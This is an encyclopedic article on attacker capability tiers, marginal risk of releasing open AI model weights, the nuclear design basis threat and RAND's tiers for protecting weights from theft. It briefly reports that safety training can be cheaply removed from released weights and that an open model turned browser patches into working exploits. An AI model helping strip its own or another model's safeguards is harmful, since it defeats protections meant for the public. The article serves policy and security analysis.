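# Attacker capability tiers and decisions to release AI model weights

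## Attacker tiers, open weights and the question of who gains

An attacker tier is a level on a scale that ranks possible attackers by capability. The lowest tier is usually an amateur with little money and no special training, and the highest is a leading state agency. Criminal gangs, terrorist groups and smaller states fall in between. Planners in nuclear security, cyber security and biosecurity use such scales, and people who study AI have adopted them. Some AI developers publish their models for anyone to download, while others keep them on their own servers. A developer choosing between the two needs some idea of which attackers would gain new abilities from publication.

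### What publication hands over

An AI model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output through a long chain of calculations. The numbers that govern those calculations are the model's weights, or parameters, and a developer who releases them publishes a large file of numbers. The developer sets the weights through training, which means running the model on vast numbers of examples and adjusting the weights until the outputs improve. Training is the expensive part, and anyone who has the finished weights can run the model without paying to train it again.

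Open weights are weights that anyone may download, run and modify. The term is narrower than "open source". Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel note in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that many supposedly open releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model. The omission hardly matters for misuse, since an attacker needs only a working model.

Under hosted access, the weights stay on the developer's servers, and users send requests and get answers back. The developer can log and filter those requests, ban an account, repair a weak safeguard or withdraw the model. A developer permanently loses these powers on publishing the weights, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government. Training a model to refuse harmful requests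 still works after release, but only until someone with the weights reverses it, which is often easy. *Public Safety*, a chapter of a 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), cites work that removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200 and kept the model's performance.

A developer cannot recall model weights after releasing them. A hosting site can delete its copy, but people who have already downloaded the file can go on sharing it. Licence terms give the developer little control over how the weights are used. Özcan and colleagues, for example, mention allegations that Chinese military users worked with Meta's models although the licence forbade it.

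Hosted access doesn't prevent all misuse either. Users talk models out of their safeguards, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria plan attacks using mostly closed AI models, meaning those available only through hosted access. Developers therefore choose between partial control over how their models are used and no control. That lack of control is also much of what honest users want from open weights. A hospital can run the model without sending patient data to anyone, a security firm can adapt it to its own network, and neither has to worry that the provider will change or retire it.

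### Uplift and marginal risk

Uplift is how much more an attacker can do with a model than without it. It depends on both the attacker and the task. A model that explains basic laboratory practice may help a novice a good deal but a trained microbiologist hardly at all.

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models, tools and information already make possible. It can be close to zero even when the model provides large uplift compared with working without a model. For example, a new open model that greatly helps an inexperienced fraudster would add little risk if an equally good model had been free to download for a year.

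The marginal-risk test entered American policy in 2024. Kapoor and colleagues presented a framework for it that year in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, and NTIA made the idea the basis of its report. Under NTIA's version a risk counts as marginal only if it meets three conditions:

1. It is greater for models with open weights than for comparable models without them.
2. It is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from less capable AI models.
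3. It comes from future releases, over and above the weights already in circulation.

NTIA recognized that the evidence its test requires to justify withholding a model may arrive only after the model's release, because researchers mostly study models that are already out. The third condition also allows many small steps to add up to a large change if every developer compares its model only with the last open one, since each step can pass the test on its own. NTIA warned that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to publish another, but nothing in the three conditions prevents this buildup.

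The baseline has also changed since then. In 2024 NTIA wrote that no existing model, open or closed, gave uplift on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons tasks relative to open sources on the internet, and that the marginal risk in cyber security was unclear. The baseline for a release in late 2026 includes open models that can build working cyberattacks by themselves.

### Two uses of one scale

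A tier scale ranks attackers but does not measure the distance between them, so the step from the first tier to the second may be much smaller than the step from the fourth to the fifth. Most scales are also nested, so attackers in each tier can do everything that those in lower tiers can. AI security planners most often cite RAND's five operational capacity levels for cyber operations, which run from amateur attempts to the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

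Such a scale is convenient for defence because its tiers are nested. The planner only has to choose the strongest attacker that a site or computer system must withstand, since protection good enough for that attacker should also hold against everyone in the tiers below.

Nesting is much less help in working out who gains from a release. The scale ranks attackers by what they can already do, whereas uplift is a change in what they can do, and that change need not grow or shrink steadily from one tier to the next. A top state agency may gain little because it already has the skill that the model supplies, and an amateur may gain little because they lack everything else that the attack requires. NTIA points out that someone who has designed a pathogen or a toxin still has to produce it, which takes expertise and equipment. The largest gain quite possibly falls in the middle of the scale, among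 groups that have money and patience but lack one kind of expert.

The literature also points to more than one tier. On weapons of mass destruction, NTIA is mainly concerned that open weights lower the barrier for non-experts. On cyberattacks, it expects the marginal risk to vary with attackers' existing capabilities. It suggests that fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new data, may be especially useful to people who attack often enough to have good data and somewhere to practise. Özcan and colleagues describe a lower barrier for well-resourced actors. These views are compatible because they concern different kinds of attack, but assuming that open weights mostly help amateurs would prejudge much of the question of who gains.

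### Expected harm as a product

A common way to make the question more exact is to break expected harm into four factors:

Expected harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

A release can raise any of the four. It can draw in new attackers, make each attempt take fewer resources so that attackers try more often, make an attempt more likely to succeed, or make a successful one more damaging. The table shows an example with three tiers, in which all the numbers are invented and harm is in arbitrary units. Where a release changes a value, an arrow runs from the old value to the new one.

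| Tier (invented) | Attackers | Attempts each per year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | 1,000 → 1,500 | 2 | 1% → 2% | 10 | 200 → 600 |
| Criminal groups | 50 | 20 → 40 | 10% | 100 | 10,000 → 20,000 |
| State agencies | 5 | 4 | 50% | 1,000 → 1,100 | 10,000 → 11,000 |

Total expected harm rises from 20,200 to 31,600 units. The amateurs show by far the largest proportional increase, a tripling, but account for only 400 of the 11,400 added units. The criminal groups account for 10,000, although none of their individual attempts is more likely to succeed than before. The question of who gains most therefore has at least two answers here, depending on whether one measures the change in an attacker's own prospects or in the harm to everybody else.

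The result depends heavily on how much damage an amateur can do. If the release also raised the amateurs' harm per success from 10 units to 1,000, their total would be 60,000, more than the other two tiers combined. Much of the disagreement over biological weapons is about how much harm an amateur's success would do.

The example also shows why tiers are useful. For the period before the release, multiplying simple averages over all 1,055 attackers would give about 950 units instead of 20,200. The few attackers who succeed most often also do the most damage. Simple averages lose that connection, and splitting the attackers into tiers restores most of it.

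An attack usually has several steps that must all work, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose an attack has a 5% chance at the first step and 20% at the second, or 1% overall. A model that makes the first step certain raises the overall chance to 20%, which is the most that improving that step can achieve. In a recent case, described on the research group Epoch AI's findings page, *Open-weight models*, the Chinese open model GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, replied that finding the flaw is one step of many, and that an attacker would still have to plant a website and catch Firefox users with it. At $1,000 the first step is within reach of quite low tiers, but how many of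 those attackers get any further depends on the later steps.

Releases can also lower the factors. Defenders use the same models to find and repair flaws, which reduces the chance of success for attackers in every tier that relied on those flaws.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The marginal risk of a release depends on what attackers can already download, so it matters how far open models trail the best closed ones. In late 2026 they trail by months, and the exact gap varies with the test.

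*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag in general ability as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag had been 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, but a lag measured this way grows by a day each day until the next open release. Epoch AI, using its own index, put the average lag at four months for January to May 2026.

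Cyber ability is more relevant to a release decision, and the gap between open and closed models looks somewhat wider there. In July, AISI found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI used 70 short tasks, ranging from those that suit a technically minded novice to those that require more than ten years' experience, and simulated company networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on the short tasks and nearly seven on the networks. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. The simulated networks also had no active defenders, so success on them does not show that a model could break into a well-defended network. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months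 behind on cyber* reported that lag for the newer GLM-5.3, based on Epoch AI's cyber index.

A model that scores well on general tests may not score well on cyber tests. Raschka puts the earlier Kimi K3 only 95 days behind at its release, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the UK institute and its American counterpart, placed it significantly below the newest leading models at cyber tasks. The measured lag also depends on whether the test data is public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public data and eight to ten months on tests with private data. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the private-data figure is probably the better guide to the capability an attacker would get.

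The comparison should include price, because cheaper runs let each attacker make more attempts. AISI put the cost of one long run against a simulated network at about $85 with either of two closed Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Publishing a model that is about as capable as the best open ones adds little to what attackers already have. A developer at the closed frontier would give them the whole gap between open and closed models at once. If an equally capable open model will appear anyway, withholding the weights only delays attackers' access to that capability. In the invented example, where the release adds 11,400 units of harm a year, a four-month delay avoids 3,800 units and a seven-month delay avoids 6,650, minus any harm done through hosted access in the meantime.

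The time is also valuable if defenders use it, which is why AISI describes the gap as preparation time. Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected defenders in April 2026. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before GLM-5.3 arrived with similar abilities about five months later. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, and have an interest in concluding that restricted release is worthwhile. Finding the vulnerabilities is still a concrete benefit of the delay, though it does not mean they have been repaired.

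The wait differs by tier. The largest open models need data-centre hardware, which an amateur would have to rent. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year or less, so an attacker limited to a home computer may wait some months longer than a group that can pay for data-centre hardware. A state agency with strong models of its own may not have to wait.

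Lambert doubts that the months matter as much as Anthropic suggests. More than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, Lambert saw little public evidence that much had changed, and argued that even an accidental release of Mythos in April would have sped up existing trends without causing a disaster. By 30 October, after a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures, Lambert still largely held this view but admitted to being nervous about it. A quiet month is evidence against predictions of immediate collapse, but much weaker evidence against slower harm, because attackers take time to adopt a tool and victims take time to notice a break-in. Counts of disclosed flaws also don't show which attackers have learned to use them.

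## The nuclear design basis threat

A nuclear plant has to set up its security before anyone knows who will attack it, so regulators define an adversary in advance. This definition, the design basis threat, sets out how many attackers a site's protection must be able to defeat, what they carry, what they know and whether an insider is helping them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, has had one in its regulations since 1979, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions About NRC's Design Basis Threat Final Rule*. A design basis threat works like a cut-off on a tier scale, but it is a list of attributes instead of a single rank.

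### How regulators write the adversary down

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published a five-step method for developing a design basis threat in its 2021 guide, *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*. The steps are to assign responsibilities, assess the threat, write the design basis threat, use it in regulation, and keep it up to date. The guide does not bind member states.

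To assess the threat, intelligence agencies, police, customs, the armed forces and the regulator pool their information about possible adversaries and judge how reliable it is. They also consider credible capabilities that nobody has yet demonstrated, because protection built only against known threats may fail against later ones. The IAEA lists 20 attributes to consider for each adversary, including motive, persistence, numbers, weapons, money, planning skill, computer skill, knowledge of the target, help from insiders, and willingness to risk death.

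The regulator then narrows this material down. It identifies the targets where an attack could have unacceptable radiological consequences and drops any adversary too weak to cause them. It may also drop adversaries who have neither motive nor intention, though the IAEA urges caution about dismissing a highly capable group on that ground alone. The regulator must ignore a site's existing defences when doing this. Otherwise it could drop an attacker because a strong fence would stop them, and the operator could then remove the fence because that attacker is not on the list.

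The regulator sorts the remaining adversaries into types and gives each type a set of attributes that could realistically occur together. Combining one group's size with another's weapons and a third's inside knowledge might describe an opponent that does not exist.

At the next stage, the regulator makes policy judgments. It may raise the assumed capabilities to allow for uncertainty or for threats that grow over time, or lower them after comparing the cost of protection with its benefit to society. A design basis threat is therefore partly a decision about how much protection to buy, even when the evidence behind it is good. Finally, the regulator adapts the description to particular sites and hears comments from those affected, including operators.

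The IAEA's model form has one column for armed attackers and one for unarmed attackers. Its rows cover the number of people, funding (low or high), insider support (active or passive), and willingness to kill and to die (yes or no). The form has no total score, so a small group with an insider and a large group without one remain separate threats.

Operators turn the threat description into attack scenarios, which specify likely routes, the time needed to get through each barrier and the chance of detection. They design their protection around these scenarios, and the regulator evaluates that protection. The IAEA suggests reviewing the threat description every 12 to 18 months, and sooner if an event anywhere changes the threat assessment. For sudden changes, it recommends prearranged alert levels, each with extra measures that operators can take immediately.

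### The American adversary

The public version of the American design basis threat is *Purpose and scope*, section 73.1 of the nuclear regulations in the Code of Federal Regulations. It covers both radiological sabotage, meaning damage that could expose the public to radiation, and theft of material usable in a nuclear weapon. It assumes the attackers are well trained, "willing to kill or be killed", and know which equipment to target. They may come in several groups through several entry points, and an insider may feed them information or join in the violence. The threat also includes cyber attack and vehicle bombs, on land or water. The public text omits the number of attackers and the size of the bombs, which the NRC keeps in restricted documents because they could help someone plan an attack.

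NRC has strengthened the design basis threat as events exposed its gaps. It added vehicle bombs after the World Trade Center bombing and a vehicle intrusion at a nuclear plant, both in 1993. In April 2003, in response to the September 2001 attacks, it increased the number of attackers, expanded the list of weapons and raised the maximum size of a vehicle bomb. Plants had until 29 October 2004 to comply. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's association, put the cost of all security improvements since September 2001 at more than $1.2 billion for the country's 65 sites.

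Congress then asked for another revision in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which gave NRC 12 factors to consider, including attackers with sophisticated knowledge of how a plant operates (Congressional Research Service, 2008). The changes under way in 2006 covered attacks by multiple teams and a vehicle bomb timed to coincide with another assault (Congressional Research Service, 2006). The final rule wrote requirements similar to those in the 2003 orders into the public regulation (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2007).

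### The dispute over cost and threat

The 2003 revision led to an argument about what a design basis threat describes. In *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, called NRC's process generally logical and well defined, but was concerned about how industry objections had entered it. NRC's threat assessment staff sent a draft to the industry and other interested parties in January 2003, and kept analysing intelligence as the objections came in. The table tracks three contested elements through to the commissioners' vote.

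| Element | Industry's objection | Staff's final recommendation | Commissioners' decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle bomb | Such a large bomb was unlikely, and some sites lacked the land for distant barriers | Smaller bomb, of the size NEI proposed | Accepted |
| Weapons | Some cost too much to counter or suggested a foreign enemy | Dropped some, kept others | Removed two more |
| Violent insider | No cost-effective defence | Kept | Kept, but plants could reduce the likelihood by vetting and monitoring staff |

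In its objections, NEI estimated that defending against one of the weapons would cost $1 million to $7 million per site at first and up to $2 million a year afterwards. It estimated that defending against the violent insider would cost $2 million to $8 million per site for equipment and $5 million a year for additional staff.

The evidence for the two weapons that the commissioners removed was fairly strong. NRC's staff reported that one had been found in weapons caches in the United States, and that the other was readily available and appeared in captured terrorist training videos. The commissioners gave no reason for the removal in the memorandum recording their decision. In their individual votes, one commissioner called the weapons representative of a foreign enemy, and another asked whether a private guard force could reasonably defend against them. A commissioner who wanted to keep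 both also considered cost, telling GAO that defending against one of them was affordable.

GAO accepted that commissioners may consider what is reasonable to ask of private guards. It objected that they had no explicit criteria for doing so, and that the staff's dealings with industry made it look as if feasibility had shaped the threat assessment. It recommended written criteria and a separate office to receive industry comments.

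NRC replied that the changes came from further analysis of intelligence and of whether the required defences were reasonable. It said it had analysed the threat and consulted industry at the same time to move quickly after the 2001 attacks, and had since gone back to doing one after the other. It rejected any suggestion that it had acted arbitrarily, argued that detailed criteria could unduly restrict the commissioners' judgement, and considered their voting records a sufficient explanation.

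In *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*, Brian, of the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, told Congress that GAO had detailed inappropriate industry influence, but GAO had described only the appearance and possibility of it. The NRC staff sided with NEI on the bomb but against it on the insider. NEI had argued from the rarity of large bombs as well as from cost, so the staff's agreement does not prove that NEI swayed them. The Department of Energy, which writes its own design basis threats for its nuclear sites, offers a more informative comparison. Its officials worked from similar intelligence and had comparable facilities to protect from sabotage, yet they included weapons that NRC left out, so evidently intelligence alone did not determine the list.

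NRC later adopted part of GAO's advice. According to GAO's follow-up record, another branch is now the first to evaluate outside comments, after the threat analysts have given senior management their initial assessment.

The cost dispute returned in 2026. In June, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) announced in *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements* that it planned to replace many prescriptive security rules, focus on "credible risks" and reduce regulatory burden. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, responded in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that the clear objective was to save reactor owners money. The regulation in force in mid-July still contained the adversary described above. In early September, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory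 Commission Proposed Rules* said the NRC had nearly finished proposing the rules in its wider rewrite.

### Who answers for stronger attackers

Wherever the regulator sets the capability threshold, some possible attackers will be above it. Under the IAEA's method, the state sets the threshold. The operator is responsible for protecting against adversaries below it, and the state is mainly responsible for those above it, though the operator may still have to help.

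The United States had a version of this division before it had a design basis threat. Since 1967 its regulations have excused plants from protecting against an "enemy of the United States", whether a foreign government or another person. NRC officials told GAO that the provision was meant for a possible Cuban attack on a reactor in Florida. In 2003 NRC did not use the provision to excuse plants from defending against al Qaeda, but it held that private guards cannot reasonably be expected to deal with every threat. Attacks from the air, for example, are mainly the federal government's responsibility.

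Even below the threshold, the operator's duty to "defeat" the adversary means only that guards have to stop the attackers from destroying or disabling vital equipment. The commissioners made clear that guards need not defeat the attackers themselves, since that might require offensive tactics that the law denies to private forces.

NRC tests this with mock attacks, in which a trained team tries to reach the equipment using only the numbers, weapons and tactics in the design basis threat. At one site that GAO observed, attackers got into the protected area in all three exercises and may have reached their targets in two. In two of the exercises, guards left their outer posts once they had accounted for the number of attackers in the design basis threat, so a breach in the perimeter was no longer guarded. A real group with one more member might have got in through that breach. The owner spent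 another $37 million on security over the next six months, and NRC judged the site's defence adequate at a second inspection.

GAO concluded that a plant's ability to resist an attack is essentially limited by how closely the attack resembles the design basis threat. The mock attacks did not directly test the response of police or other outside agencies, so they provided little evidence of how well the state would perform its share of the duty.

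### Stronger adversaries for more dangerous material

Nuclear regulators take a graded approach, requiring sites where an attack would do more harm to withstand a stronger attacker. The IAEA recommends considering a design basis threat specifically for the theft of Category 1 nuclear material, the highest category, and for sabotage that could have severe radiological consequences. For less dangerous material, a regulator can write a simpler description of the threat, called a representative threat statement, and prescribe the protective measures itself.

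At the time of GAO's review, the Department of Energy set its most demanding design basis threat for sites holding nuclear weapons or the material to make them. NRC likewise assumed a stronger adversary at licensed sites with weapons-usable material than at power plants. Energy officials told GAO that the theft or detonation of a weapon would have consequences "orders of magnitude" greater than sabotage. NRC added that thieves have to get in and out, while saboteurs who are willing to die only have to get in.

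Grading can put a weapon in the threat description for one type of site and leave it out for another, even though both face the same terrorists. NRC's staff dropped certain weapons from the power-plant description partly because terrorists had rarely used them, but recommended including some of them for sites that store weapons-usable material. The assumed adversary therefore depends partly on what the site holds. Grading puts the most effort into lowering an attack's chance of success where a successful attack would do the most harm.

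### Applying the method to published weights

The method transfers fairly easily to weights that a developer keeps private, because the servers have a perimeter and the developer acts as the operator. RAND has matched levels of protection to levels of attacker in much the same way.

The early steps still make sense for weights that a developer plans to publish. The developer would have to name the adversaries it has considered, give its reasons for excluding any, and reconsider those exclusions when the reasons no longer hold. It would also have to say who bears the remaining risk. The ban on counting existing defences still applies, so a developer should not exclude an attacker because the model's refusal training is supposed to stop them. An operator might later remove a defence at a nuclear site, but with open weights the attacker can remove the refusal training.

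The 2006 dispute is also a warning for decisions to release model weights. NRC was at least separate from the companies that paid for protection, but a developer deciding whether to release its own model both writes the threat description and bears the commercial cost of withholding the model. There is therefore a stronger case in AI than in nuclear security for separating threat analysts from people with a stake in their conclusions.

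The later steps do not transfer to the release of model weights. An attack scenario at a reactor consists of barriers, delays and chances of detection, and someone running a downloaded model on their own machine meets none of these. Any protection is at the eventual target, which may be a hospital or a bank. A nuclear operator and the state divide the duty of protection between them, and both know where the threshold is. Publishing weights passes the risk to many organisations, most of which have not agreed to take it on and may not know that the threat they face has changed.

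A design basis threat also treats attackers' abilities as given. A higher fence does not change those abilities, but publishing a capable model can add to the tools, skills and knowledge that the IAEA lists among an adversary's attributes. In this respect, a release is more like an event that prompts regulators to review their threat descriptions than like a site to protect. An open model with strong cyber abilities might be a reason to revise the cyber part of the nuclear design basis threat.

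When the NRC strengthened the adversary in its design basis threat in 2003, plants added barriers and guards. When inspectors find a fault, they stay until the operator fixes it or puts a temporary measure in place. A developer can likewise add protections and fix faults in a model it hosts, but not in copies that people have already downloaded.

The nearest nuclear equivalent is the IAEA's advice that a state may design a new facility for a stronger adversary than its current assessment indicates, to avoid expensive upgrades later. A developer releasing open weights has to include all of that margin in the original decision. It would need to consider the attackers it expects for as long as the model remains useful to them, including any better tools that others build around the model. The model may be useful to attackers only briefly if a stronger open model soon appears, and for longer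 if it is well ahead of its rivals at release.

The margin also needs a limit, since a planner who assumed the strongest conceivable attacker would never publish a model or license a reactor. Nuclear regulators can plan for a weaker attacker because the state has accepted responsibility for stronger ones. A developer could do the same only if a public body had agreed to take on the remaining risk and had the means to handle it.

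## RAND's five operational capacity levels

RAND's operational capacity levels combine traits that a nuclear design basis threat lists separately into a single rank. They come from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a May 2024 report by Sella Nevo and five co-authors for RAND, a non-profit American research organisation. The report, which is about preventing theft of the weights of leading AI models, divides cyber operations into five levels, OC1 to OC5, and describes a security level to withstand each, SL1 to SL5.

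RAND left out models whose weights are already public, because guarding one copy achieves nothing when anyone can download another. Planners therefore have to adapt the levels before using them to decide whether to release weights.

### People, time and money

| Level | People and skill | Time | Budget | Infrastructure and access at the start | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None | Hobbyist hackers; experienced hackers attacking at random |
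| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One person broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal cyber infrastructure, no access to the target | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority attacks |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates | Ten experienced professionals in information security | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access to the target | Famous criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies |
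| OC3, insider threats | An insider with much less expertise | Not specified | Much less | Significant access to the target's sensitive resources | Disgruntled employees |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people experienced in hacking, human intelligence, physical operations and other fields | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources | Many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
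| OC5, top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

Each row sets an upper limit, so a team of five professionals with $200,000 would fall under OC3. The titles are only examples, and the definition applies if a title conflicts with it.

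RAND grades individual operations, so the same group can operate at different levels. A capable hacker group counts as OC2 when it attacks whoever is vulnerable, and may reach OC3 when it spends months on one target. The top cyber-capable countries can run more than 100 operations a year at OC4 but reserve OC5 for a handful. The level a developer faces therefore depends partly on how much a state wants the developer's weights.

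The budget per person is about $100,000 at both OC3 and OC4, and $1 million at OC5. Compared with OC3, OC4 adds a wider range of skills and the help of a state, which can provide legal cover or intercept communications. These budgets cover a single operation and leave out whatever the attacker has already built. States reuse their tools, so one more attack costs them far less than it would cost a newcomer.

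### How RAND scored the attacks

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, and four more were independent experts who had worked at such companies. The others were six government specialists in national security, six people from the security industry and two experts on insider threats.

RAND then compiled 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways for a thief to reach the weights or get closer to them. They fall into nine categories, including exploiting software flaws, misusing passwords, breaking into buildings, tampering with the supply chain and recruiting insiders. RAND included most vectors because it found a documented case. It included others because several experts reported cases that were not public, or because most of the experts who commented thought a new kind of attack was likely.

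For each vector, the experts estimated how likely an operation in each tier was to succeed, on a scale from 1 to 5. Each score covers a range of 20 percentage points, from a chance of up to 20% for a 1 to more than 80% for a 5.

The experts gave initial estimates, commented on drafts of the scores and then discussed them in workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the vectors, and some offered ranges or remarks instead of numbers. The final scores are therefore the authors' estimates of the experts' typical view, not true averages. The authors also disregarded claims that known cases contradicted, such as the claim that an attack was infeasible for a tier that had already carried it out several times. This check mainly catches scores that are too low, because known cases provide little evidence against a high score.

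### From a score to a security level

RAND treats an attack as infeasible for a tier that scores 1, and puts defences against it in the lowest security level whose matching tier scores higher. For bribing staff or otherwise gaining their cooperation, OC1 and OC2 score 1, OC3 and OC4 score 4, and OC5 scores 5, so defences against bribery start at SL3. SL2 does not cover insiders at all, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

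At SL3, a developer gives fewer people access to the weights, requires several people to approve sensitive actions, and runs a programme to detect insider threats. Authorised staff can reach the weights only through software that makes copying harder. SL4 adds occasional integrity tests for employees, and SL5 adds supervision of everyone with physical access.

Besides applying the rule, the authors considered how measures interact and how many overlapping defences a system needs in case some fail. They revised the levels with the experts over several rounds.

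| Level | What it should stop | Some typical measures | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Likely stops OC1 | Multi-factor login, access logs | Not specified |
| SL2 | Likely stops most of OC2 | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews | Not specified |
| SL3 | Likely stops OC3 | Restricted access to weights, insider-threat programme | Two |
| SL4 | Likely stops most of OC4 | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave | Four |
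| SL5 | "Could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of OC5 | Storage cut off from outside networks, supervised access | Eight |

RAND defines the highest security levels in more cautious terms. In 2024 it judged that nobody could yet achieve security level 5 (SL5), and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' safety policies, points out that RAND defines the attacker in numbers but attaches no probability to "likely". This gap affects the lower levels too. A developer whose defences stop 60% of OC2 operations and one whose defences stop 95% could both claim SL2.

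### What a score measures

Each score is an estimate of how likely one operation is to succeed against an average technology company with roughly SL1 protection. If an attack is meant to defeat a particular defence, RAND assumes the company has that defence. An attack counts as successful if it directly helps the attacker get closer to the weights, even if other steps remain, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean the attacker is likely to steal a model. A theft that took three independent steps, each scored 4, would have an overall chance of success between about 22% and 51%.

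The scores also don't account for the number of operations. RAND notes that when many attackers in a tier try, the chance that at least one succeeds is higher than the score indicates. An attack with a 10% chance of success scores 1 and counts as infeasible, but ten independent attempts would have a 65% chance of at least one success. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which uses RAND's OC3 and OC4 labels for attacks on other organisations, estimates the number of attackers as a separate factor.

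The scores mostly measure capability but also willingness, because the experts had to consider whether an attacker would go ahead given the cost and the risk. A military takeover of the site scores only 2 even for OC5, which presumably reflects reluctance as much as inability.

### Uneven steps between tiers

The scores, unlike the ranks alone, show roughly how far apart the tiers are. The table below counts the vectors scored above 1, which RAND considers feasible, and those scored 4 or 5, which have a more than 60% chance of success.

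| Level | Vectors scoring above 1, out of 38 | Vectors scoring 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 10 | 0 |
| OC2 | 15 | 2 |
| OC3 | 29 | 13 |
| OC4 | 37 | 18 |
| OC5 | 38 | 29 |

The step from OC2 to OC3 makes 14 more vectors feasible, the largest increase of any step. The step from OC4 to OC5 adds only the military takeover, but raises the number of vectors with a good chance of success from 18 to 29. On these estimates, a top-priority state operation can use almost the same kinds of attack as a standard one but is much more likely to succeed. The counts weight all vectors equally, although some matter more than others, and part of the increase at OC3 comes from how RAND assembled that tier.

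### Several traits on one scale

RAND acknowledges that attackers differ in funding, expertise, workforce, infrastructure and existing access to the target, and that a single scale simplifies these differences. It describes the tiers as thresholds along a continuum and advises readers to adjust their defences if the attacker they expect does not match a tier.

The scale works best when an attacker's traits rise together, as they roughly do from a hobbyist to an intelligence agency. Insiders don't fit this pattern, because they may have little money or hacking skill but already have access. RAND placed them in OC3 because defending against them takes about as much investment as defending against a criminal syndicate, though the measures only partly overlap.

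OC3 therefore contains hackers, disgruntled employees and terrorists. For each attack vector, RAND scored whichever type of attacker was best at it, so one OC3 score may describe a syndicate and the next an employee. Possibly no real attacker has all the abilities scored for OC3. The IAEA warns nuclear regulators against such composites, but RAND has a reasonable defence of this one, because SL3 has to stop everybody in the tier and so combines the measures against all of them. The composite is much less useful for estimating uplift, because a model that supplies hacking skill would help some of these attackers more than others. A terrorist group may have money but no skilled hackers, while an employee has access but no team.

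RAND also defines each tier to include the abilities of the tiers below it, and no score in the table falls from one tier to the next. The table is therefore not independent evidence that stronger attackers can do everything weaker ones can. For example, a researcher who works with the weights every day already has access that a foreign agency would first have to acquire.

The alternative is to describe each of an attacker's traits separately, as nuclear regulators do. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), a paper about open-weight releases, cites RAND's tiers but profiles attackers by six attributes.

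### Where the experts disagreed

The experts agreed much more about what attackers at OC1 to OC3 could do than about those at OC4 and OC5. They differed little over ordinary digital attacks, but widely over physical intrusion, supply chain attacks and human intelligence, where states have the greatest advantage. Most agreed that nobody could be very sure about attacks specific to AI systems.

Disagreement over the security levels followed the same pattern. Experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and differed on the details of SL3. On the highest levels, some thought SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Experts also disagreed over how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted to cut the number to the low tens, which others called unnecessary or unworkable.

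Secrecy probably explains much of this. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. An estimate based only on detected attacks would therefore be too low for the upper tiers, but outsiders cannot check the expert testimony that supplements it. The scores for OC4 and OC5 deserve less confidence than those for OC1 to OC3, though the table presents them all in the same way.

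### The 2026 extensions

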